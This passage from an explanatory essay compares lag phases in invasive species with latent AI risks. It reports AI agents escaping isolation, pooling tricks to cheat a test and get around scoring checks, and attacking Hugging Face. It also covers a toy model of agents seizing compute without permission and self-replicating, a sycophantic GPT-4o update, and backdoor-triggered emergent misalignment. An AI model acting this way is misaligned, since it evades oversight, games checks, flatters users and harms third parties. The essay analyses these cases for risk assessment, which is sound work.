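These studies establish the Allee effect much more firmly than they connect it to a lag. The closest link comes from Johnson and colleagues, who found that the moth's range expanded in pulses about four years apart. They suggest that people carry moths far beyond the range, where new colonies fail until populations at the range's edge grow large enough to send more colonists. Their simulation reproduced the four-year pulses only when it included both a strong Allee effect and long-distance transport. This explains pauses in an invasion that was already under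 way, not a delay after the escape in 1869. Liebhold and Tobin (2006), in *Growth of newly established alien populations*, found lags both in the moth's historical spread and in the invasion models they compared with it. They offered Allee effects and chance only as a partial explanation for why real populations departed from those models. An Allee effect may have lengthened the early delay, but the delay does not prove that an Allee effect was present.

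### Common ragweed

Common ragweed (*Ambrosia artemisiifolia*) is wind-pollinated, and most of its seed comes from crosses between plants, so an isolated plant may set little seed. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* estimated how many plants a new population needs to reproduce successfully. The minimum was five on river banks and 10 to 16 in other habitats, apart from grassland.

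The study treats these low numbers as a warning that ragweed can multiply from a very small start. With a threshold of 16 plants, many stray seedlings could die out, but a single batch of seed might produce enough plants to exceed it. The threshold could hold the species back for decades only if arrivals were extremely rare or very scattered. The case is therefore good evidence that small numbers limit reproduction, but not that they cause long lags.

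### A threshold for AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the same idea to AI. They consider agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, gain computing power without permission and use it to run more agents. Such a population might die out while small but grow once large, even if no individual agent became more capable. Nobody has observed such a takeoff. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory", a deliberately simple model not meant to give precise predictions.

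A member of the population is a running AI system that can help to add others. A copied model does not count until it is running and taking part. Existing agents also count if the population recruits them. The equation compares additions with losses:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

An attempt to add agents takes an average time τ, during which a fraction μ of agents is lost, for example because defenders shut them down. If the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability *p*(*N*), it adds κ new agents for each existing one. The population grows on average when *p*(*N*) exceeds the threshold *p*_crit = μ/κ.

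If the agents work separately, each one's chance of success does not depend on how many others there are. Additions and losses then both rise in proportion to the number of agents, and there is no threshold in numbers. A threshold appears only if collaboration makes success more likely in a larger group. Rare failures can also appear because use is heavy, but this is a different effect, since heavy use does not raise the chance of failure in any one case.

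To describe collaboration, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of sequences but removes only a constant share of the remaining failures. They assume that agents divide the search efficiently and share what they find, so that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. This gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

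where *p*_ref is the success rate of a tested group of *N*_ref agents. The exponent β measures the gain from collaboration. Doubling the group multiplies the remaining probability of failure by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *p*_crit gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The population needs a success rate of 20% to grow, and β is 0.035. The fraction is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents.

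Suppose that 10% of the agents are lost in each round and that a success adds half as many agents as already exist. The required success rate is then 20%. A group of 16 loses 1.6 agents per round and gains 0.8 on average, so it shrinks in the laboratory. A group of 32 would shrink too, because its success rate is only 12.2%. If the model were right, the risk would be latent at release, its trigger condition would be the number of collaborating agents, and a test of 16 agents would not reveal it.

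### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

The formula is extremely sensitive to β, because β appears in the exponent as 1/β. Other small changes also have a large effect on the result. The last three rows below come from alternative versions that Crawley and Tanaka worked out, and the others follow from the formula.

| Change to the example | Threshold (agents) |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
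| β doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| β halves to 0.0175 | about 13,400 |
| The 16 agents succeed 13% of the time, not 10% | about 176 |
| The 16 agents succeed 7% of the time | about 1,180 |
| Growth needs a success rate of 25%, not 20% | about 2,930 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off in large groups | 550 |
| Overcrowding reduces useful work in very large groups | 761, with decline again above about 2,610 |

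If a laboratory ran 100 trials and the true rate was 10%, the standard error would be three percentage points, so sampling error alone could produce the change from 10% to 7% or 13%. In the versions where useful work levels off or falls, there may also be no threshold. With a slightly lower β, populations of every size would decline.

There is little evidence for choosing β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a set of software-security tasks, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol used. In the example, these values give thresholds from about 1,780 down to 88. On difficult web searches, β was higher, from 0.113 to 0.328. Each value rests on only three group sizes, and neither set of tasks tests whether agents can add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore use the fits only to check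 that the model is consistent with the data.

The constant loss rate is another weak point. A larger population is presumably easier to notice, so defenders might shut down a greater share of it. In the example, 1,000 agents succeed about 22.1% of the time, so the population grows by only about 1% per round. If defenders removed 11.1% of the agents per round at that size instead of 10%, the growth would stop. A large population might also become better at avoiding detection, in which case the constant rate would overstate its losses.

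The model also assumes unlimited resources. With β at 0.035, the success rate would reach 50% only with more than 300 million agents. Long before then, the population would probably run short of computing power or of other agents to recruit. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge both assumptions and suggest letting losses and additions vary with population size. This could raise the threshold, cap the population above it or remove it.

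When many moths look for mates separately, their good and bad luck largely averages out, but the agents in this model share one attempt, which succeeds or fails for all of them. Near 463 agents, four rounds in five bring a 10% loss and one brings a net gain of 40%. After four failures and one success, the population is about 8% smaller than at the start. The average across many populations stays level only because a few lucky ones grow a lot. A population above the threshold may therefore still fail to take off, and a smaller one could take off through luck.

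### Do agents pool their discoveries?

The threshold depends on agents sharing useful findings. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the most detailed account of the collaboration in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

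They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Many posts offered ways to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked across tasks.

Some of this sharing gave agents information that none could have got alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not learn how the scoring worked and then use that knowledge. Several agents arranged for details of the scoring process to reach the board after they had finished, which helped the others at some risk to their own results. Agents also shared failures, as when one agent's run appeared to end permanently after a risky experiment and others warned the group not to repeat it. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar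 ability would probably not have reached alone.

Pooling also spread mistakes. The agents believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check. According to METR, OpenAI had apparently not implemented it, so the early cheat would have worked. Agents also interfered with one another's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a plan. Much of the work depended on a few coordinators, one of which issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. A group that relies on coordinators may stop gaining from extra members once its coordinators are overloaded.

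The incident is strong evidence that agents can pool discoveries without being told to. It can't be used to estimate β, because nobody compared groups of different sizes on the same task, and METR found it difficult to determine how much of the coordination helped. Other evidence is mixed. Crawley and Tanaka cite work by Zhan and colleagues in which success on software tasks kept rising with group size up to 1,024 agents, but also cite evidence that the extra work of coordinating can cancel the benefit.

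### Raising the number of agents in steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing". A laboratory would gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment, measure how their success changes, estimate the threshold and keep deployments below it. It would repeat this for each new generation of models, because the threshold is lower for more capable agents. Agents are currently used in much larger numbers than they are tested in. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16 agents, but the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem.

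Testing in steps would replace some guesswork with measurement, but the effects of small steps are hard to detect, and large steps can overshoot the threshold. In the example, going from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points, and a laboratory would need roughly 3,300 trials at each size to detect this reliably. Going from 16 to 256 agents raises the rate to 18.3%, which about 270 trials at each size could detect, but it takes the test more than halfway to the threshold. If β were 0.07, the larger group would already be well past it.

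A controlled test also cannot measure everything in the formula. The loss rate depends on how quickly outside defenders respond, and the number of agents added depends on how much computing power a success makes available. *N* may also differ from the number of agents a company deploys. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. To set a safe limit on deployment, a company would therefore need to estimate how many agents might collaborate, and OpenAI had not expected any to do so.

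## Can a change in the newcomer itself end a lag?

A lag caused by an Allee effect can end while every plant, moth or agent stays the same, but a lag could also end because the newcomers themselves change. For example, a plant that flowers too late to ripen its seed before the first frost might survive for decades in a few warm spots, then spread once some of its descendants flower earlier.

Biologists proposed this long before they could test it. Hawks traces the idea to a 1960s conference on colonising species, where the zoologist Ernst Mayr suggested that a mutation might explain the sudden spread of the collared dove. In 1999, Crooks and Soulé knew of essentially no case where anyone had shown that genetic adaptation was important to an invader. Researchers have since found many invaders that evolved after they arrived, but it is much harder to show that evolution ended a lag.

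### Where useful variation comes from

Selection can act only on inherited differences, and the quickest source of these is variation the founders already carried. Suppose that 1% of the copies of some gene in a new population are a version that causes earlier flowering, and that these copies leave 10% more descendants than the others. In the simplest model of selection, the ratio of early to late copies rises by 10% each generation. The early version then makes up about 9% of all copies after 24 generations and half of them after 48. For an annual plant, that would take 48 years, and a botanist would notice little change in the first 24.

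White clover seems to have adapted from variation of this kind. *Haploblocks contribute to parallel climate adaptation following global invasion* found large stretches of DNA, inherited as blocks, that vary with climate in parallel on different continents. The same blocks occur in the native range, so they did not have to arise after the clover was introduced.

A useful new mutation can take a very long time to appear in a small population. If one arises in one plant per million, a population of 500 produces one about every 2,000 generations, while a population of five million produces five in each generation. Many useful mutations then vanish by chance while they are still rare. Hawks reports Crooks and Soulé's estimate that selection does little to counteract such chance effects until a population reaches about a thousand. New mutations are therefore a poor explanation for how a tiny population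 escapes a lag, though they better explain why an invader might keep improving once it is common.

Founders may also lack useful gene versions found in the native population. Most plants carry two copies of each gene, so ten founders carry 20 copies. If a version makes up 5% of copies in the native population, the chance that all 20 lack it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a version at 1%, the chance is 82%. If another 50 plants later arrive from the same source, the chance that none of the 60 plants brought the 1% version falls to 30%.

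But most of the genetic differences within a population come from common versions of genes, which small groups usually keep. Ten founders retain on average 95% of the original diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. The loss becomes serious if the population stays at ten, because it then loses another 5% of the remaining diversity each generation. Some invaders also do well with less diversity. *Adaptation to bioinvasions* (Nota, Bertolino and colleagues, 2024) describes research on Argentine ants in California, whose colonies are so alike genetically that they rarely fight one another. This lets them merge into huge colonies that dominate other ants.

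Later arrivals can bring in missing gene versions, and if they come from a different region, crosses can produce combinations that neither stock had. Hawks gives the example of a Cuban lizard whose repeated introductions to Florida and elsewhere brought new variation into small populations. But mixing does not always help. Nota and colleagues explain that two long-separated populations may each have evolved gene versions that work well within their own population but make the offspring of a cross sterile or unable to survive.

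Crosses between species can have larger effects. Oxford ragwort was probably not introduced but arose in England as a cross between two Italian species that gardeners grew together at Badminton in the late seventeenth century. It then escaped and spread throughout the United Kingdom.

### Evolving out of an Allee effect

Evolution might also rescue a population that is too sparse to grow. In *Allee effects, adaptive evolution, and invasion success*, Kanarek and Webb modified a version of the threshold equation so that the threshold could evolve. They assumed that individuals differ genetically in how well they cope with low density, for example in their ability to find mates. Selection favours those that cope best, which lowers the threshold for the whole population.

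Let *u* be the population's density as a share of the most the habitat can support, and let *T* be the threshold on the same scale. Leaving out movement across space, the model becomes

du/dt = ru(1 − u)(u − T)

dT/dt = −4εrT(1 − u)

Here *r* scales reproduction and ε is the amount of genetic variation in the trait. If ε is zero, the threshold never moves and any population below it dies out. Otherwise the threshold falls, and does so faster when the population is sparse, because selection is then stronger. A population that starts below the threshold survives if the threshold drops below its density before the population dies out.

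In their main example, the threshold *T* starts at 0.3 and the density *u* at 0.25, and *r* is 0.6. Without genetic variation the population goes extinct. With ε at 0.02, both density and threshold decline at first, but the threshold declines faster. Solving the equations step by step shows that the two values meet after about 8 time units, at a density of about 0.23. The population then recovers and passes half of the habitat's capacity at around 24 units. For the first 14 units its density stays between 0.22 and 0.25, so an observer would see long stagnation followed by rapid growth. The time units do not correspond to any particular number of years.

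The model shows that such an escape is possible, but several of its assumptions make escape more likely. Genetic variation stays constant, whereas a real population would lose some as it shrank. Adapting to low density brings no disadvantages. The model also leaves out chance events, and in theory every population would eventually recover, because the threshold keeps falling while an almost extinct population declines ever more slowly. Kanarek and Webb therefore had to count a population as extinct once its density fell below 0.0001.

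A later paper, *Overcoming Allee effects through evolutionary, genetic, and demographic rescue*, modelled the trait as depending on several genes and compared the effects of evolution with those of further immigration. In the model, new arrivals helped most by increasing the population's size. If that is right, a lag that ends after a second introduction is only weak evidence for a genetic cause, even if the new arrivals brought new genes.

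### Did the change come before the spread?

*Using herbaria to study global environmental change* cites a survey of invasive plants in Australia in which 70% of the species had changed in at least one trait over time. If most invaders change, whether or not they had a lag, then a change in one that did is weak evidence of why its lag ended. The change may have followed the spread, because a plant that moves into new climates faces new selection pressures and a larger population produces more mutations. The most useful studies therefore date the change and compare it with the date of the spread.

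Purple loosestrife (*Lythrum salicaria*), a Eurasian wetland plant, was present in North America by the early 1800s. According to *Greater flowering and response to flooding in Lythrum virgatum than L. salicaria*, it remained scarce in much of the continent until the mid-1900s. In *Rapid Adaptation to Climate Facilitates Range Expansion of an Invasive Plant*, Colautti and Barrett (2013) tested whether the plant had adapted to local growing seasons. They took seed from two northern, two intermediate and two southern populations, planted seedlings of all six in gardens in Virginia, southern Ontario and northern Ontario, and measured seed production over four years.

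Plants from the north flower earlier and at a smaller size. This helps them in the north, where the growing season is short, but Colautti and Barrett found that early flowering reduced reproduction by a factor of three in southern gardens. The experiment is strong evidence that the plant adapted to climate, but much weaker evidence that this adaptation ended the lag. Historical records show the plant spreading into central and northern Ontario after the 1940s, and genetic data suggest that the northern plants descend from southern ones. Colautti and Barrett conclude that the northern populations diverged after the plant had moved north. Early flowering may have let the plant thrive and continue spreading there, but it cannot explain why the plant first spread north when it did.

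Wu and Colautti (2022), in *Evidence for continent-wide convergent evolution and stasis throughout 150 years*, followed the same trait through 3,429 dried specimens collected between 1866 and 2016. Because a plant's stage of flowering depends on the weather as well as its genes, they used more than 12 million temperature records to estimate how much warmth each plant had received before it was collected. They checked the method against the three gardens, and the results agreed well.

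On the East Coast, where the plant was well established before 1866, flowering time already matched the length of the growing season in the earliest specimens. In the Midwest, the match developed gradually after the plant established around 1900. In the West, where it arrived in the 1920s, the match is still weaker. Flowering time evolved at a fairly steady rate for about a century and then almost stopped changing. The record shows no sign of a sudden genetic change that ended the lag in the mid-1900s. A gradual change could still have carried some populations past a critical point, but the specimens do not show that it did.

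The timing fits better for Pyrenean rocket (*Sisymbrium austriacum*). In *Rapid genetic adaptation precedes the spread of an exotic plant species*, Vandepitte and colleagues (2014) compared DNA from native plants, old specimens of the introduced population and introduced plants spreading today. Genes that affect flowering time had diverged strongly while the plant was still establishing, before it spread. They conclude that this adaptation "possibly assisted" the plant in overcoming environmental constraints. Their caution is justified, because the adaptation could have come before the spread without causing it. A direct test would be to grow plants with the old and new gene versions side by side in the places the species later invaded and measure whether the plants with the old versions fail.

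New genetic types can also appear near the end of a lag without it being clear that they ended it. *Senecio madagascariensis*, a South African weed known in Australia as fireweed, first entered an Australian herbarium in 1918 but expanded rapidly only in the 1980s. In *Genetic Bottlenecks in Time and Space*, Dormontt, Gardner and colleagues (2014) obtained usable DNA from 223 Australian herbarium specimens. Two genetic types absent from the earlier specimens appeared in 1975 and 1983, both within 35 kilometres of the port of Sydney. Simulations suggested that collectors would probably have picked up at least one of them earlier if both had always been there. Dormontt and colleagues think that new plants probably arrived from South Africa shortly before the reported end of the lag in 1988.

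They leave open whether those arrivals ended the lag. The two types remained rare and two older types continued to dominate, so a superior strain does not seem to have replaced the residents. But the markers came from chloroplasts, which usually pass through seed alone, so useful genes from the newcomers could have spread in pollen without appearing in these data. The newcomers might also have included plants of the common types. A related species in Germany provides a clearer parallel. It stayed local around Bremen for 70 years until plants from elsewhere arrived by a different route and, according to research that Dormontt and colleagues cite, overran the slower residents.

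Most studies of evolution in invaders compare living plants from the native and introduced ranges. In *Post-introduction evolution of a rapid life-history strategy in a newly invasive plant*, Woods and Sultan (2022) made this comparison for *Polygonum cespitosum*, an Asian annual that reached the United States between about 1910 and 1940 and became officially invasive in 2003. They chose 17 American and 18 Japanese populations from areas with similar temperatures, and first grew one generation under uniform conditions so that differences between the parents' environments would not distort the results. In the next generation, most of the American populations had a faster life cycle than the Japanese ones, which led to much higher seed production in a short growing season.

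The plants had evolved, but the comparison cannot show whether they did so in 1950 or 2005. Sultan, Horgan-Kobelski and colleagues (2012), in *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations*, dated evolution more closely by comparing generations from the same introduced populations. They found that reproductive output had increased over 11 years. Evolution this fast could plausibly end a lag, although the plants could equally have kept improving after something else ended it.

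Some evidence goes against the idea that useful traits arrive late. *In the beginning* (Flores-Moreno, Garcia-Trevino and colleagues, 2014) used British herbarium specimens to track leaf area, leaf shape and height in three introduced plants, including Oxford ragwort, over about two centuries. A straight line fitted the first hundred years better than the exponential curve that would be expected if the traits had first stood still and then changed rapidly. Flores-Moreno and colleagues suggest that selection is strongest just after arrival, when the plant is least suited to its new home. Three species are a small sample, and seed production or flowering time may matter more for spread than leaf shape.

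Several causes can also act at once. *Uncovering the genomic basis of an extraordinary plant invasion* found that the genetic make-up of common ragweed in Europe had changed greatly since its arrival. The likely reasons include repeated introductions, chance, crosses with related species and rapid adaptation. The plants may also have escaped some of their diseases.

Of these cases, Pyrenean rocket is the best candidate for a lag that ended through adaptation, but even there, adaptation has not been shown to be the cause. Managers still have reason to keep out further imports of a species that is already established and apparently harmless, because new plants could increase its numbers and bring genes that are useful to it.

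### What changes in an AI system after release?

A released model does not mutate, because its weights, the numerical settings that training produced, stay fixed until someone changes them, as developers do through further training. Developers and their customers also rewrite the system's instructions, connect it to new tools and allow it more computing time per task. In systems that store notes from earlier conversations, however, memory builds up through use without anyone approving each addition.

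An update can introduce a harmful tendency within days. GPT-4o, then the standard model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had been in public use for eleven months when OpenAI released a new version on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

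In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have worsened the problem together. Before the release, automated tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery, and it proceeded with the release.

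Eleven months of experience with GPT-4o could not have revealed a tendency that the update created or greatly strengthened. The cause is also clearer than in any of the plant cases, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and could restore the old version.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a limited set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. It can also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on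 narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), the team reported rates of up to 50%.

In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same code did not produce the broad misbehaviour. The flaws alone were therefore not responsible, and the apparent deception probably was. The team also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its hostile answers to other questions then also depended on that phrase, so a tester who did not know it would have found very little wrong.

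Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that harmful fine-tuning increased the activity of internal patterns in such models associated with badly behaved characters in text. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something the model had already learned, which is closer to selection on existing variation than to a new mutation. Some of the risk may therefore be latent in the original model and triggered by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

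A system can also become more capable while its weights stay the same. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for finding, editing and testing code. It solved about 12.5% of a set of real software problems, compared with 1.3% when it was given relevant files and had to write a solution without tools. The model is now old, but the comparison isolates the effect of the tools and the way of working.

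More computing time can have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It gave seven models two simulated networks to attack, one of which required 32 steps. Each attempt had a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens and showed no sign of levelling off in the range tested.

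The person running the attack could get this gain with a larger budget and no extra skill. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what the model could already do at release. The danger could grow as computing became cheaper, even if nobody modified the model.

The main difference from the plants is that people make most of these changes deliberately and can record them. A developer can keep every version of a model, give an old and a new one the same tasks and compare the results. Botanists can at best grow stored seed beside its modern descendants, as Sultan and colleagues did, and few species have suitable seed in storage. Deliberate changes can still have unintended effects, as the GPT-4o update did, but with good records an investigator can at least find out what changed and when.

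Those records often omit changes made outside the developer. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may rewrite the model's instructions or give it new tools without telling the developer. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Betley and colleagues produced the same kind of misbehaviour in one such model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune a downloaded copy privately, and the developer has no reliable way to know that the altered version exists.

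## Can a change in the surroundings end a lag?

An unchanged species or AI system can become harmful because its surroundings change. The Lake Mendota outbreak described earlier is one of the best-documented examples among introduced species, because researchers could search samples from the years before it.

### The water fleas of Lake Mendota

The spiny water flea (*Bythotrephes longimanus*) eats other zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in open water. It had reached the Great Lakes by the early 1980s. Experts did not consider Lake Mendota suitable for it, because the lake is warm and rich in nutrients. A monitoring programme had netted the lake's zooplankton every two weeks outside the ice season since 1976 but did not report the species before 2009. That autumn there were about 300 spiny water fleas per cubic metre of water. UW-Madison Center for Limnology's *What Lies Beneath* puts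 the total at 150 billion. They ate so many of the native algae-eating zooplankton that the lake lost about a metre of water clarity.

Researchers at first assumed the species had just arrived. Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016) tested this in *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, using stored samples, lake mud and a population model.

The monitoring programme stores half of its samples without counting them. Walsh and colleagues counted every stored sample from 2003 to 2008 and the stored September to December samples from 1997 to 2002. They found two spiny water fleas, both in a sample from October 2008. The species was therefore in the lake before the cold summer of 2009, but two animals caught nine months earlier do not show that it had been there for long.

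The evidence for a longer stay comes from tail spines, which sink to the bottom and last well in the mud. In March 2015 the team took a core of sediment from the deepest part of the lake, cut it into one-centimetre slices and counted the spine fragments in each. They dated the slices with lead-210, a radioactive form of lead that decays at a known rate. The oldest slice with a spine dates from 1994, give or take five years, so even the latest plausible date is about a decade before the outbreak. The number of spines rises sharply in the slice dated 2009, give or take four years.

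A few spines in each slice cannot show whether the animals reproduced in the lake every year or kept arriving and dying out. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that water fleas could have arrived constantly from Lake Michigan, more than 120 kilometres away, or from an undiscovered population nearby. If so, this was not a sleeper population, which by definition sustains itself. Spear and colleagues write that the water fleas evaded as many as 200 routine samplings, but that count also depends on their having been there throughout.

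The population model links the outbreak to the weather. Spiny water fleas usually reproduce without males, which lets their numbers rise quickly. Sometimes they also produce males and lay resting eggs, which can survive in the mud for up to three years. The model tracks both the swimming animals and the resting eggs, using measured water temperatures to set how fast the animals develop, breed and die. Their development slows sharply above 25°C, which Lake Mendota exceeds in most summers.

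July 2009 was the coolest July in Madison since at least 1895. Air temperatures averaged 18.7°C instead of the usual 21.9°C, and the lake's surface never passed 25°C. The bottom water had also warmed to 4°C, which cues the eggs to hatch, unusually early that year, around 1 March. In the model, the population grew for about a month longer than usual and did not collapse in summer as it usually did, and the egg bank grew by more than 1,300% in one year.

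The outbreak did not end when the weather returned to normal. The next three Julys were warmer than average, and July 2012 was the hottest on record, yet the water fleas stayed abundant. In the model, they persisted because the huge egg bank restocked the lake each year. In the simulation, it took three to four very hot years in a row to push the population back below the level that the nets could detect.

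The model's simulation starts with eggs already in the mud in 1999, so it shows only that a population already present could have stayed sparse and then exploded, not that the species was there. The lake also stayed below 25°C in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2004 without an outbreak. Walsh and colleagues suggest that those years were not favourable enough, since the eggs would have hatched 33 to 43 days later than in 2009, or that the species was only just arriving in some of them. Either is plausible, but they had only one outbreak to test the idea on. The model also predicts large numbers in early summer that the team did not observe. Temperature may partly stand in for other influences, such as fish that eat more water fleas in warm water.

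The account also fits a later event. July 2014 was the fourth coolest on record, and that autumn the lake's native *Daphnia*, which the spiny water flea eats, collapsed for more than 250 days. The evidence makes it close to certain that the flea was in the lake earlier, and likely that it lived there continuously. A cold summer is the best available explanation for the outbreak, but this is an inference.

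### Other triggers

Spear and colleagues list 21 cases in which a change in the surroundings set off, or could set off, an outbreak. Some of the changes were slow. On the German island of Sylt, common cordgrass stayed sparse for about 15 years. Researchers think it began to spread quickly once spring water temperatures passed the 4°C it needs to germinate and the 7°C it needs to photosynthesise. Steady warming of a fraction of a degree each decade can therefore have an abrupt effect. Other changes were brief, as when exceptionally heavy rain in southeastern Australia let the stored seeds of St John's wort germinate.

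Changes in nutrients may have triggered blooms of two microscopic algae in Canadian lakes. Scientists first thought the algae were newly introduced, but sediment showed that both species had been there for a long time. For one of them, a suspected trigger is a fall in phosphorus, which lake managers normally welcome.

Conservation work has also released introduced species from their enemies. On Santa Cruz Island in California, grazing livestock disturbed the ground enough for fennel to establish but kept it scarce. More than a century later, once the animals were gone, fennel crowded out the native vegetation. On Bird Island in the Seychelles, an introduced ant multiplied after people eradicated the rats that preyed on it. New food can also allow an introduced predator to multiply. Cats lived on Macquarie Island for 60 years with little effect on its native birds. Then people brought rabbits,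 which fed a larger cat population, and two native bird species disappeared from the island.

A lag can end when a species that the plant depends on arrives. Three species of foreign fig tree grew in Florida for decades without the wasps that pollinate them. When the wasps arrived, the trees began to reproduce and spread. Before then, the trees were not strictly a sleeper population, because they could not sustain themselves. They still posed a latent risk, which a survey of the trees alone would not have revealed.

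The list shows how varied triggers can be, but not how often they work. Researchers usually look for a trigger after an outbreak, so the list is unlikely to include populations that had the same wet summer or pollinator but stayed rare. At least two of the 21 cases come from models rather than observed outbreaks.

### Reaching a better climate

A plant may also survive for decades in a barely suitable place and start to multiply only when someone carries its seed somewhere better. Robeck and colleagues tested this idea on plants from their nine-region study by comparing the climates where collectors found them during and after the lag. They used 553 species with lags of at least five years and at least 15 records from each phase.

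For each record they looked up eight measures of temperature and rainfall, which made it a point in an eight-dimensional space. They then measured the distance between the centre of the points from the lag and the centre of the later ones:

D = √((x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ))

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two centres, and *S* describes how much the eight measures vary and how they vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a 2°C shift count for more in a species whose records all come from similar temperatures than in one that grows from the coast to the mountains. To see whether chance could produce such a distance, the team shuffled the records between the two phases 1,000 times. They called a shift significant if it was larger than 95% of those from the shuffled records.

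The shift was significant in 446 of the 553 species, or 81%. On average, 44% of the later records lay outside the range of climates recorded during the lag. In most regions, the later records came from colder places.

A plant that begins to spread for any reason will reach new climates, so these figures alone do not show that climate ended the lag. Robeck and colleagues therefore took 1,849 species without a lag, split each one's records at a random date into an earlier and a later part, and measured the same distance. The distances were significantly smaller than in the species with lags. In the United States, Britain and Australia, the species that had expanded furthest geographically also tended to have less new climate in their later records, which suggests that the climate shifts are not just a by-product of covering more ground.

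The control leaves room for doubt, because a species without a lag may already be spreading in the earlier part of its record, which would leave it fewer new climates to reach in the later part. Real lags also contain a much smaller share of the records than a random cut would usually put in the earlier part. The study compared about 61,000 records from lag phases with 1.5 million from afterwards. Robeck and colleagues found that the distance shrank as the number of records from the lag grew. They suggest that larger early populations may shift less, or that more records may describe the early climate range more accurately. They conclude that reaching new climates "may play a role" in ending lags and that they cannot rule out sampling problems or changes in the climates a species tolerates. The results also varied widely between countries, with 106 of 119 species shifting significantly in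 the United Kingdom but only 6 of 27 in South Africa.

For this comparison, Robeck and colleagues deliberately used one set of climate figures, for 1950 to 2000, so a hillside has the same climate in their data whether someone collected a plant there in 1880 or in 2010. Their results therefore concern plants that reached new places. Global warming may also have ended some lags in places where the plants already grew, but this method could not detect that.

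### Picking out likely sleepers

Before outbreaks begin, managers would like to know which quiet populations a warmer climate will favour. O'Uhuru, Morelli and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying new invasive plants in the face of climate change*, tried to answer this for the northeastern United States, where 1,795 introduced plants have established populations. They narrowed the list to 169 plants that had already caused trouble elsewhere. Each was either regulated by another US state or both invasive somewhere in the world and under consideration for regulation in the Northeast.

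They then searched the scientific literature for evidence of harm and found 49 plants linked to losses of native diversity and 94 with social or economic costs. To estimate the effect of climate change, they compared the winter minimum temperatures and annual rainfall of places where each plant is abundant with the present and expected climate of the Northeast. Conditions for abundant growth improved for 81 plants. Eighteen plants had ecological impacts and improving conditions but still grew in fewer than 20 northeastern counties, a short enough list for managers to act on.

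The method depends on a record of harm elsewhere, so it will miss a plant that has not yet had the chance to do damage. It also covers only one kind of trigger, so it would not flag a plant that can't spread until a pollinator arrives or a single freak season occurs. The spiny water flea had a long record as an invader, but a forecast based on average temperatures would have rated Lake Mendota less and less suitable for it as the lake warmed. It is too early to know how many of the 18 plants will spread, or how many of the other 1,777 will.

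### Hospital models that stayed the same

AI systems also depend on conditions that their developers do not control. Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of this dependence, because they record both a model's predictions and patients' outcomes.

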